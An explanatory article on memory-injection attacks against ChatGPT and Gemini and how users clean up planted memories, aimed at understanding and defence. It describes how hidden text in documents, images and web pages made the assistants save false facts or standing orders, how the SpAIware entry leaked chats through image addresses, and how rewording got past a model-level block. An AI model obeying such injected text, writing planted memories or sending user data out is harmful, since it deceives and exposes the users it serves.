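# Cleaning up after memory-injection attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

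## How ChatGPT and Gemini keep memories, and how outsiders can write to them

Memory injection is an attack on AI assistants that keep notes about their users. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or image. When a user asks the assistant to read it, the assistant follows the instructions and saves a false fact or a standing instruction to the user's long-term memory. The saved entry can affect conversations on unrelated subjects weeks later. Security researchers demonstrated such attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in 2024 and 2025.

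After a successful attack, the vendor can issue a fix, which is a change to its software or model that blocks a step of the attack from then on. Someone also has to do the cleanup, which means finding and removing what the attack stored and restoring whatever it deleted. Because of how ChatGPT and Gemini store and reload memories, a fix does not do the cleanup.

### Why an assistant needs stored text

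The language model behind ChatGPT or Gemini takes in text, called the prompt, and generates a continuation. It carries nothing over from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and uses a knock-knock joke as an example. For the model to respond sensibly to "Orange", the developer's program has to send the joke's two earlier lines along with it. Chat products resend the earlier messages out of the user's sight, which is why a conversation feels continuous. A new chat starts with an empty transcript.

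The software around the model therefore provides memory across chats by saving some text elsewhere and copying it into the prompts of later chats.

### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory with a small share of users in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea got it on 29 April, the technology site Thurrott reported, and free users had it by September.

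ChatGPT places a block of hidden instructions, the system prompt, before every conversation. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Willison (2024) got the model to print this block and found that it described a new tool named "bio". A tool is software outside the model that carries out a request when the model writes a message addressed to it. ChatGPT stores any text the model addresses to bio, and that text reappears in later conversations.

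In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions that she has a toddler who loves jellyfish. The model writes a short note, called a saved memory, to the bio tool, and the software adds it to a list on her account. The reply on her screen carries the notice "Memory updated", which OpenAI added after its first test, and she can click on it to inspect the change. Later, she opens a new chat and asks for help with a birthday card. Before her request reaches the model, the software copies the list into a section of the system prompt labelled Model Set Context. The model receives the note along with her request and suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

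The list of memories goes into every new chat. *HackedGPT*, a 2025 report by the security company Tenable, describes the memories as static text that accompanies the system prompt and affects each response. The report also notes that a memory can specify the form of answers as well as record facts about the user. An entry asking for emojis, for example, would affect an answer about tax as much as one about cooking.

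ChatGPT came with memory switched on and could save entries without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from people who had obtained their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The researchers traced each entry to the message that had triggered it and searched that message for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". Only 84 messages, about 4%, contained an explicit request. A keyword search misses requests in unusual wording, so the true share may be somewhat higher, but ChatGPT still saved most of the entries without being asked.

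Users can open the list of saved memories in settings and delete one entry or all of them, or tell ChatGPT in a chat to forget something. Deleting the chat in which an entry arose does not remove the entry, and neither does turning the feature off. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* states that saved memories stay until the user deletes them.

### Gemini's saved info

Google launched its counterpart, saved info, on 19 November 2024. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests and adjust its answers* reported that at first only paying Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it, and only in English. Free accounts began to get it in February 2025, according to Android Central's *Gemini's free version now supports saved info for personalized responses*.

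Saved info is also a list of short texts. Users can type an entry into a settings page or ask Gemini during a chat to remember something. When asked, the model calls a memory tool, much as ChatGPT's model calls bio. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include a fact (the user teaches English) and an instruction (always give vegetarian recipes). Keeping both kinds in one list is convenient for users, but it also means that an attacker's standing instruction does not look out of place there by its form alone.

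Gemini shows a notice when the memory tool runs, with a link to the saved-info page. When an answer uses saved info, the label "Your saved info" usually appears among the sources below it, though Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. Users can edit or delete single entries on the saved-info page, which is also where they can turn off the use of saved info.

The two products differed most in what could trigger a memory write. Google's instructions cover entries that a user types in or asks for, whereas OpenAI also let ChatGPT save details on its own. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger notes that Gemini also generally does not invoke certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted material. This restriction appeared to him to cover the memory tool, but he found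 a way around it.

Both designs have since changed. Newer versions of ChatGPT replace the list with a memory summary, an overview of the user that the software continually rewrites (OpenAI, *Memory in ChatGPT*). Gemini has also drawn on past chats since 2025, when Citron announced the feature in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. The attacks of 2024 and early 2025 concerned the lists.

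### Indirect prompt injection

Outsiders can write to these lists because of a weakness that predates them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named it indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions hidden in a page, file or message as if the user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example in which a user asks an assistant to find apartments that meet certain criteria. One landlord has hidden an instruction in his listing to select that apartment regardless of the user's preferences. If the injection works, the user gets a poor recommendation and doesn't know why.

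The attack works because the user's request and the landlord's listing reach the model as text in the same prompt. Greshake and colleagues compared this to a computer that cannot tell data from code. Vendors train their models to give outside text less authority, but this only partly works. OpenAI calls the problem hard and unsolved, and Tenable expects no systematic solution soon. Screening incoming text also has limits. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the more advanced attacks resemble social engineering, so catching them means detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognise it.

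If outside text can steer the model into giving a bad recommendation, it can also steer the model into calling a tool, including the memory tool. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this a year before ChatGPT had the feature. They attached a simple note store to a test application built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and injected text caused the model to copy part of the injected instructions into the store. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The instructions, which in this harmless version made the model talk like a pirate, then took effect again.

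In that experiment, the user had to ask for the old notes. ChatGPT's 2024 design removed this obstacle for attackers by automatically loading the list into every new chat. A few months after launch, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* showed that outside text could create entries in real ChatGPT accounts and delete all of a user's existing ones.

Later models are still vulnerable. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, paired realistic documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories for the assistant to save. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials. Results varied widely by model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 15 of the 200 trials that aimed to change an assistant's later actions. The researchers imitated each assistant's memory tool as closely as they could, but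 these laboratory rates do not measure how often users of the finished products fall victim.

### Write path, stored entry, loading and effect

An entry that exists because of an attacker's text and not the user's wishes is a planted memory. What a fix does to one depends on where in the attack the fix acts, and a little notation from Pulipaka and colleagues makes this easier to see. Let M be the stored memories, U what the user supplies in one chat (including any attached document), and W the process that writes memories. After the chat, the store is

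M′ = M ∪ W(U, M),

that is, the old entries together with any new ones. In a later chat the user supplies U′. A retrieval process R selects entries from the store, and the model G generates the answer

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The attack succeeds if W writes the planted memory, R selects it, and the answer y then serves the attacker. ChatGPT's 2024 list met the second condition almost automatically, because R returned the whole list.

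The notation separates four things. The write path, W, is the route by which outside text can cause a memory entry to be created, changed or deleted. The stored entry is the text in M′. Loading, R, copies the entry into a new chat. The effect is the resulting change in y. It may be only a biased answer. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that plants a preference for one brand of drinks, which then biases the user's shopping conversations. A more damaging effect needs a leak channel, a route by which the assistant can send the user's data to an attacker. In the ChatGPT cases, this was usually an image on the attacker's server. A planted memory makes the assistant display the image with the user's words in its web address, so the request for the image sends those words to the attacker.

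| Part of the attack | What a software fix can change | What happens to a planted memory already in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Write path | Stop outside text from triggering the memory tool, or ask the user to confirm each entry | It stays in the list and keeps loading |
| Stored entry | Nothing; removing it is cleanup | It stays until the user or the vendor deletes it |
| Loading | Filter entries, or weigh them by trust, before they enter the prompt | It stays in the list but does nothing while the filter catches it |
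| Effect, including the leak channel | Block the harmful action, such as loading the attacker's image | It stays and keeps loading; it can still mislead if it also contains false facts |

Research on defences follows much the same division. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of such defences in normal use, groups them by whether they act at writing, at reading or just before an action, and notes that those acting at reading leave storage unchanged. A defence at writing can't stop anything written before its release. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains why injection matters more when an assistant has memory. Without memory, the harm ends with the request, but an assistant with memory can store injected text that does nothing on arrival and load it later.

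A dormant entry is a planted memory that is still stored but currently can't do its intended harm. Turning off ChatGPT's memory makes every entry dormant, and turning it back on reactivates them all. A vendor can also make an entry dormant by blocking the channel it uses to leak data. For example, OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism checks whether the assistant is about to send something from the conversation to a third party, and if so, either asks the user or stops the transmission. It doesn't change the memory list. OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the ChatGPT Mac app likewise blocked a leak channel but left stored memories in place. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reported that websites could still plant memories after the fix, and advised users to review their memory lists. If an attacker later finds a way past such a block, an old entry can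 start leaking data again without a second injection.

A vendor could delete planted memories from its users' accounts itself, but it would need to distinguish them from wanted ones. Checking whether the user asked ChatGPT to save a memory wouldn't help, because Dash and colleagues found that users hadn't asked for 96% of ordinary entries either. Partly for this reason, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, treat forgetting and rollback as a separate phase of a memory's life. They call for records of where each entry came from and for earlier versions that a user or vendor can restore. ChatGPT's 2024 memory list gave users little information of this kind. It showed a date for each entry, but Embrace The Red found that this was not the date ChatGPT saved it.

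## May to September 2024: false memories in ChatGPT and the fix that left them in place

In May 2024, within weeks of ChatGPT's memory feature reaching paying subscribers, Johann Rehberger tested whether text from a third party could write to it. He tried placing the text in a document in a connected cloud drive, an uploaded image, and a web page that ChatGPT opened while browsing. All three eventually worked, though some took more effort than others.

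### Three routes into the memory list

The document test used a new feature that let ChatGPT read files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. Rehberger wrote a Google Doc containing a bulleted list of things to remember and referred to it in a chat. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory, according to Embrace The Red. The simplest version of the document contained little besides the instructions. For a video, he hid them in a longer text, and that version planted more memories. According to Fox News, ChatGPT treated the user as a 102-year-old who lived in the Matrix and thought the Earth was flat. When Rehberger opened a new chat, ChatGPT used the planted memories.

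Rehberger got the image test working first. A user uploads a picture and asks for an analysis, and the model reads instructions in the picture and calls the memory tool. He saw no sign of any defence on either route.

Injecting memories through browsing was harder. ChatGPT fetched his page but did not call the memory tool, although injections through the browsing tool had been very easy a year earlier. He first suspected a real security control, such as a rule in the software that disables tools once a web page is in the conversation. Such a rule would work regardless of the page's wording. The other possibility was that the model, or a second model screening the text, had become better at spotting suspicious instructions, in which case a differently worded page might succeed.

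Different wording did succeed two or three times, when a page contained instructions to create both a picture and a memory and Rehberger saw ChatGPT produce both. He also had some success with instructions that took effect only after a later message from the user, though he called this method flaky. He concluded that the defence probably existed only in the model's behaviour.

It did not hold for long. In a follow-up post on Embrace The Red, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, he reported web pages that could add or delete memories "close to 100%" of the time, after what he called minor prompting tricks. His first page for adding memories sometimes failed if the account already had some, so he wrote another that handled a full list better.

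Two of the May findings matter especially for cleanup. Injected text could create dozens of entries at once, and it could also delete every memory the user already had. To clean up the added entries, the user has to find the false ones among the real ones. If the attack deleted the user's memories, removing entries can't bring them back.

The main warning sign was the "Memory updated" notice, but even that was ambiguous because ChatGPT occasionally called its tools for no reason. An odd entry might have come from an attacker or from a model error.

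Planted memories could also contain worse things than false facts. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a paper collecting his demonstrations against many vendors' products, describes a memory that made ChatGPT refuse to give any further answers.

### OpenAI's "Model Safety Issue" label

Rehberger reported the May findings to OpenAI, which closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

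The label followed rules that OpenAI had published a year earlier for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reported that the bounty excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses. OpenAI said in the rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It wanted people to report them on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

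Planted memories arguably belong in this category. The bio tool worked as designed, storing whatever text the model addressed to it, but the model mistook a document's instructions for the user's. OpenAI had recently published research on this mistake. According to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a main cause of prompt injection is that language models often give a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. The paper proposes training models to rank them. Such training lowers the success rate of attacks, but a company can never declare the bug closed. Rehberger accepts much of this. In *Trust No AI* he contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text reaches a database as a command. He notes that developers have precise instructions for preventing SQL injection but none for preventing prompt injection.

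He objected to the label because of the damage the attack did. It altered data in a user's profile, which then affected all of that user's later conversations. Security specialists use the term "integrity" for protection against improper changes to data, and consider it a basic property of a secure system. A stranger who can empty a user's memory list has violated it, whether by exploiting faulty code or by getting the model to follow planted instructions. OpenAI's own rules also left room for this view, because they made an exception for prompt problems with "an additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the bounty covered. The bounty covered ChatGPT, and it is easy to verify that someone's memories have been deleted.

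Several of the remedies Rehberger proposed did not depend on a better model. ChatGPT could stop calling the memory tool automatically once an outside document was in the chat, limit how many memories one message could create, and ask the user before deleting them all. OpenAI already let people who made custom versions of ChatGPT mark an action as consequential, which meant the user had to approve it. Rehberger writes that OpenAI decided saving a memory did not need this approval.

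Asking users to confirm each memory would have meant frequent prompts, because ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) similarly argues that frequent warnings about links can train people to click through them without thinking. Blocking the memory tool after a document arrives would interrupt users less, but it would frustrate someone who wants ChatGPT to remember a detail from her own file. Rehberger also warned that a model might still call a tool at random. These are good reasons to expect an imperfect fix, but they don't explain why there was none. "Model safety" describes the cause of the attack fairly well but the remedies poorly, since several of them were ordinary software changes.

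Another researcher had similar trouble reporting a ChatGPT flaw that summer. Schwartzman's *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) showed that injected text could make ChatGPT reveal personal details, such as a user's age, by choosing which of several listed web addresses to open. OpenAI's bounty scheme judged his report not applicable. He then contacted MITRE, an American organisation that assigns public reference numbers, known as CVEs, to software flaws. MITRE found the report interesting but could not issue a number because ChatGPT is a web application that its customers do not control. The Japanese agency IPA told him that OpenAI's terms of use prevented it from acting. He published in June, with the flaw still unfixed.

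In March 2026, OpenAI announced a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent, meaning an assistant that can act on her behalf, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. The announcement mentions the Browser and ChatGPT Agent products but not memory, so it is unclear whether planting a false fact in an ordinary chat would qualify if nothing leaked.

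### url_safe and the apps that lacked it

Rehberger's next report to OpenAI combined a planted memory with a data leak, which made it harder to dismiss as a matter of model behaviour. The method of leaking data was older than ChatGPT's memory feature.

The attack leaked part of the conversation by putting it in the web address of an image. The app requests the image automatically, so the user doesn't have to click on anything.

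Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in April 2023. Microsoft fixed the same weakness in Bing Chat that May with a rule that stopped browsers from loading such images, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI took until December and chose a different method.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how that method, url_safe, worked at launch. When a reply contained an image, the ChatGPT web page first sent the image's address to an OpenAI service, which classified it as safe or unsafe. If it was classified as unsafe, the page never requested the image, so the attacker's server received nothing. Willison (2023), in a note under the same title, found this design "a bit weird" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites.

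OpenAI did not publish how the service reached its verdicts, which looked erratic from outside. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT loaded nine of them. An attacker could use such images to spell out stolen text, with one request per character. Rehberger sent the word "hi" this way. The method was slow and more likely to attract the user's attention, so url_safe still made large leaks much harder.

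OpenAI did not publicly explain the basis for the verdicts until January 2026. It said that the check, in its current form, compares an address with an index of pages that a web crawler has found independently of any user's conversations. An address that the model has just composed from someone's private message is unlikely to be in that index. By then, researchers had found further ways around the check, including one that Tenable reported to OpenAI in December 2024.

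The Mac and phone apps had a more basic problem. OpenAI's server checked whether an image should be loaded, but only when the app sent a request, and an app without the code to do that would load the image unchecked. The iPhone app that was current in December 2023 had no such code, and Rehberger pointed out that OpenAI would have to add the check to each app separately. He suggested moving it to the server, which would cover every app at once. He guessed that OpenAI had put it in the web page for speed, so that replies could appear on screen word by word.

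In 2024 OpenAI released its Mac app without the check that had already protected the web version for months. Embrace The Red reported that the Android app lacked it too. In 2026 Rehberger described this as a common problem in large engineering organisations, where a good defence exists but not every developer knows about it or uses it.

### SpAIware

By itself, the image leak usually ended with the chat in which it began, because a new chat started without the attacker's text. Memory removed that limit. In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a complete demonstration against the Mac app, which he later named SpAIware. It worked as follows:

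1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The model follows them and saves a memory. This time the entry is a standing order to add an image from the attacker's server to replies and to put the conversation in the image's address.
3. The user later opens a new chat on some other subject. The software copies her memory list into the prompt, including the planted entry.
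4. She sends a message. The model answers it and adds the image. The Mac app, which has no url_safe check, requests the image immediately, and the request carries her words and ChatGPT's reply to the attacker.

The last two steps repeat in every new chat as long as the entry remains and the app keeps loading the image. The image is invisible in the video, so the replies look normal. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or password, and the leak would continue even if the original web page disappeared.

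The May tests had already established the second step, and the image leak had been known for over a year. In June, Rehberger combined the two. Embrace The Red says he had deliberately left this combination out of his May post, which dealt with misinformation and scams.

The page he first used stopped working at some point in July. He found another wording that worked, and the published video shows it. Whatever had changed in ChatGPT blocked the first wording, but a page could still cause ChatGPT to write to memory.

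Press reports mostly described SpAIware as a Mac problem. The technology site TechSpot noted that Rehberger had tested it only in the Mac app, that the web version was immune, and that it was unclear whether other versions were vulnerable. Rehberger's posts suggest the problem was wider, since the phone apps had shipped without the same check, but he published no full demonstration on a phone.

On the website, url_safe blocked the image that would have leaked a user's conversations, but it did not stop a page from planting the memory entry. Because the memory list belongs to the account rather than to one app, a user could have picked up the entry while browsing on the website and begun leaking her conversations when she next opened ChatGPT on her Mac. Rehberger did not demonstrate this sequence, but nothing in the design he described would have prevented it.

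### What version 1.2024.247 changed

In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the Mac app, which could no longer send messages to an outside server by loading an image. Rehberger presented the attack at the BSides Vancouver Island security conference on 20 September. He wrote that OpenAI had not fixed the hacking of memories through prompt injection. A website or document could still use the memory tool to store arbitrary memories.

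He did not describe the change in the app's code, but OpenAI most likely added the url_safe check, since he had traced the leak to its absence. Fox News gave a somewhat different account, in which the model no longer followed links in its own responses. It also reported that version 1.2024.247 "encrypts conversations", which seems to confuse it with an earlier update that fixed a flaw unrelated to memories or images. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024) reported in July that a developer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, had found the app storing chats unencrypted on the user's disk, where other programs could read them. OpenAI began encrypting those files in version 1.2024.171.

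Applied to the four parts of the attack, the September fix looks like this:

| Part of the attack | Before version 1.2024.247 | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Write path | Documents, images and suitably worded web pages could add or delete memories | Still open |
| Stored entry | Stayed in the account until someone deleted it | The same |
| Loading | ChatGPT copied the whole list into every new chat | The same |
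| Effect: leaked conversations | The Mac app loaded the attacker's image and sent the conversation with the request | Blocked in the updated Mac app |
| Effect: false facts and refusals | The entry changed ChatGPT's answers | The same |

A SpAIware entry saved in July was therefore still in the account in October. ChatGPT still gave it to the model at the start of each chat, and the model might follow it and write out the image's address. On an updated Mac, however, the app would not load the image, which left the entry dormant.

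How much data the entry could still leak depended on the user's devices. A Mac app that hadn't been updated still had the leak, because the fix was a check in the app itself. Phones are harder to assess, because Embrace The Red names only the Mac app as fixed and gives no date for a fix on iPhone or Android. The post does end by urging readers to update their ChatGPT apps. If the phone apps still lacked the check that September, the same entry could have been harmless on a user's laptop but active on her phone. Even an app with the check could leak small amounts of data, as the experiment with 36 images had shown.

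Entries that did not rely on a leak stayed active after the update. ChatGPT could still treat a user as 102 years old, since a false fact can affect its answers without an image. The entry that made ChatGPT refuse to answer also needed no contact with an attacker's server. The update did not restore memories that an injected instruction had erased.

Some coverage made it easy to miss that the fix was incomplete. The opening of The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) describes a "now-patched" vulnerability that could have let attackers plant spyware in ChatGPT's memory. Someone who read no further might well have concluded that OpenAI had stopped attackers from doing this. Lower down, the article correctly says that OpenAI closed the route by which data got out and repeats Rehberger's advice to look for suspicious memories and remove them. TechSpot called the update a partial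 fix. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*, likewise reported that the patch had stopped ChatGPT from sending the data out but had not fixed the memory problem.

### What OpenAI said about entries already stored

OpenAI appears to have made no public statement in 2024 about memories that such attacks had already planted. Its one known comment on the case, which Fox News published later that year, was about defending against new attacks. The company called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research" and said it responds to new techniques either in the model, through the instruction hierarchy, or with defences in the application. Neither approach would delete a memory that was already stored. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI about the false-memory exploit and whether more patches would follow, but had received no answer when the article appeared.

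OpenAI's *ChatGPT macOS app release notes* have no entry between 6 August and 30 October 2024. The October entry covers several weeks of improvements, including changes as small as a new fade effect for text, but mentions neither the leak nor memories. A Mac user who relied on these notes would not have learned that her conversations might have been leaking, or that she had a reason to check her memory list.

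OpenAI's general instructions for the memory feature, quoted in The Hacker News's report on SpAIware, told users that "you must delete the memory itself". This applied to entries planted by an attacker as well as those the user had wanted, but users could follow it only if they knew the entry was there.

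## Cleaning a ChatGPT account by hand in 2024

One memory that Rehberger planted in 2024 was hard to overlook because it stopped ChatGPT from answering any questions. In the demonstration described in Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, ChatGPT reads a document with hidden instructions and saves a false memory that the user likes to have every question answered with a notice that ChatGPT is under maintenance. ChatGPT shows "Memory updated" once, then responds with the maintenance notice to whatever the user asks, in that chat and in every later one.

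Rehberger calls this a persistent denial of service. Once the memory existed, the attacker had nothing more to do, whereas someone who knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic has to keep sending traffic. The user could recover by finding and deleting the entry in her memory list, or by switching off the memory feature. Rehberger told readers to expect to spend the holidays cleaning up their parents' ChatGPT memories, and wondered when something like antivirus software for AI memory would appear.

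If a planted memory makes ChatGPT refuse every question with a maintenance message, the user will notice a problem, though she might wait a day or two before suspecting her own account. She has no reason to look for a memory that leaves the replies looking normal, as SpAIware did. If a memory makes ChatGPT favour one brand of running shoe, for example, she gets a sensible-looking recommendation and buys the shoes. An attacker who wants a memory to last will therefore choose one with no obvious effect, and the user will find it only if she happens to check her list of saved memories.

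### What each control removed

OpenAI's announcement and early press guides describe several controls that a user might have tried after an attack, but only some deleted anything from the memory list.

| Control | What it did in 2024 | The planted entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trash icon beside an entry | Deleted that entry | Gone |
| Telling ChatGPT in a chat to forget something | Had the model delete a matching entry | Gone, if the model picked the right one |
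| "Clear ChatGPT's memory" button | Deleted every entry | Gone, along with the entries the user wanted |
| Switching memory off | Stopped ChatGPT from creating or using memories | Still stored; loaded again once memory was back on |
| Deleting the chat | Removed the conversation from the user's history | Still stored, and loaded into every new chat |
| Temporary chat | Kept memory out of that one chat | Still stored, and loaded into the next ordinary chat |

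Sources disagree about what turning off ChatGPT's memory does. VentureBeat reported in spring 2024 that it only stopped ChatGPT from storing new information, so a planted entry would have kept working. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT neither creates nor uses memories while the feature is off. Rehberger's advice fits OpenAI's account, since turning off memory could end the maintenance messages only if ChatGPT stopped loading the entry.

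Popular Science's *ChatGPT remembers things about you now* suggested typing "forget" and a description of the memory. This relied on the model to carry out the request, which was a weakness when a planted entry contained instructions for how to answer. The user in Rehberger's demonstration might have received another maintenance message and been unable to tell whether ChatGPT had deleted anything. Using the trash icon on the settings page avoided this problem.

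Deleting the chat left the memory entry in place. It was still useful, because a user who returned to the chat would put the attacker's text in front of the model again, and the model might save the memory a second time. But the chat was also the best evidence of where the entry had come from, so a careful user would have read it first, then deleted the entry, and then the chat. OpenAI now advises deleting both to remove something fully, which matters more since ChatGPT began drawing on past chats.

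A temporary chat removed nothing either, but it was a good test for a planted memory. If ChatGPT answered normally there and gave the maintenance message everywhere else, the memory list was an obvious place to look. The test now needs an extra step. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these chats can use existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off at the start.

Some people relied on opening a new chat, which isn't a memory control. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, using ChatGPT's memory as their main example. Some of them believed that memory lasted only as long as one conversation, so they would open a new chat to reset ChatGPT when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This works only if the instruction is in the old conversation and not in a saved memory.

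### What the user had to go on

To use the trash icon, the user had to know which entry to delete. The main warning sign was a "Memory updated" notice above a single reply, which someone reading ChatGPT's summary of a long document could easily have missed. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost of the past*, interviewed 40 people in China, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. Thirty didn't know about the notice, and only five understood how long-term memory worked. The participants had an average age under 23 and were recruited through personal contacts, so these numbers don't carry over to users in general. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, mention that in their own tests the notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved a memory, so even a watchful user could have missed an update.

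Once the notice had gone by, the user had to judge the entries by their wording. An odd entry is suspicious but doesn't prove an attack, because ChatGPT also saves odd things from ordinary conversations. In the donated data that Dash and colleagues studied, one entry records that the user describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. Another says that the user has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House "in their model", which the user had in fact written, presumably about a political simulation. An attacker can also make a planted entry look ordinary. Standing instructions deserve a closer look than facts because an attacker can do more with them, though lists that no one has tampered with contain them too.

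In May 2024, the date ChatGPT displayed with each memory was not the date it was saved, and Rehberger couldn't work out what it meant. A user who remembered opening a strange web page on a particular day therefore couldn't rely on the dates to find what ChatGPT had saved that day. This may have improved by 2025, when Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* described a timestamp on each entry without repeating the warning about dates.

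The user's data export held a much better record. OpenAI lets users download their conversations as a data file, and the exports that both teams of researchers analysed included the model's messages to the bio tool. Each message can be matched with the conversation it came from and with what the user had typed just before. A user could in principle have discovered that a puzzling entry arose moments after she asked ChatGPT to summarise a stranger's document, but she would have had to know that the record existed and search a large technical file for it. The memory page could have shown her the same information.

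### "I never asked for this"

Two studies of donated data show that a user would do a poor job of finding injected entries if she kept whatever she had told ChatGPT to remember and treated the rest as suspicious. She might try this if she had no record of where the entries came from.

The first is the February 2026 study by Dash and colleagues, which found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of entries. The study's 80 donors came from Prolific, a research recruitment website, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of them, and the researchers found no requests from 40 of those 65.

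In September 2026 Zaman and Hoque published a larger count from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It covers 7,051 memory updates from 766 people, who had donated their full ChatGPT histories up to February of that year. In 95.36% of cases, the user's message just before the update contained no detected request to remember something. To detect requests, the researchers searched these messages for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They allowed for typing errors and different spellings by accepting any phrase at least 80% similar to one on their list, based on the number of letters inserted, deleted or replaced. They chose 80% after checking 200 messages by hand, because a looser limit picked up questions such as "do you remember the news?" and a stricter one missed obvious misspellings.

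Neither figure is exact. Both teams looked only at the last message before an update, so they would have missed requests made earlier in the chat, and Zaman and Hoque's list had no phrases in Nigerian languages such as Hausa. The data also run well past 2024, and ChatGPT's behavior may have changed over that time. Still, the two teams used different donors and somewhat different methods, and their results were within a percentage point of each other. Unless the true share of unrequested entries is far lower, a user can't infer much from finding an entry they didn't request.

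Suppose a list has 100 entries and one of them is planted. By Dash and colleagues' figure of 96%, the user didn't ask for about 95 of the 99 ordinary entries. She didn't ask for the planted one either, so the rule leaves her with about 96 suspects. The chance that any one of them is planted has risen only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 96. The rule works slightly better in reverse, since an entry she clearly remembers asking for is probably safe, but that clears only about four entries.

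A more useful test is whether she ever said anything that could have led to the entry. Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories. It rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased and another 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and no support for 4%. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these comparisons and mostly agreed with the model's ratings. If the planted entry is unrelated to anything she said, this test picks it out along with about nine of the 99 ordinary entries, which leaves her with about ten suspect entries instead of 96.

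That is the best case, because it assumes that she remembers her conversations as well as a model that has just reread them, and that the attacker didn't guess something plausible about her. GPT-4o also couldn't see uploaded files, so some of the entries it called unsupported had a legitimate source. ChatGPT apparently learned one person's name from a file attached to a request for a cover letter. A user may be right that an ordinary entry came from a document she uploaded, but she could wrongly believe the same of many planted ones.

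### Ten entries on one list

In this invented example, a physiotherapist asks ChatGPT to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. A few weeks later, in the autumn of 2024, she reads through her memory list and finds ten entries.

| Entry | Where it came from | What a careful user would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Works as a physiotherapist | She mentioned it | Keep it |
| Prefers metric units | She asked ChatGPT to remember it | Keep it |
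| Likes Tarnwick running shoes | Planted | Keep it, since she runs and has asked about shoes |
| Has a daughter who is learning the cello | She mentioned it | Keep it |
| Was born in 1922 | Planted | Delete it |
| Now works as a lighthouse keeper | She changed the job of a character in her short story | Delete it, perhaps suspecting an attack |
| Prefers short answers without warnings | Planted | Keep it, since it sounds like something she might have said |
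| Is planning a trip to Porto | She mentioned it | Keep it until the trip is over |
| Enjoys Icelandic crime novels | She was looking for a present for her father | Delete it |
| Wants a picture from an unfamiliar web address in every reply | Planted | Delete it |

The physiotherapist asked for only one of these entries, the one about metric units. If she deleted everything else, she would remove all four planted memories along with five that ChatGPT had saved in the ordinary way.

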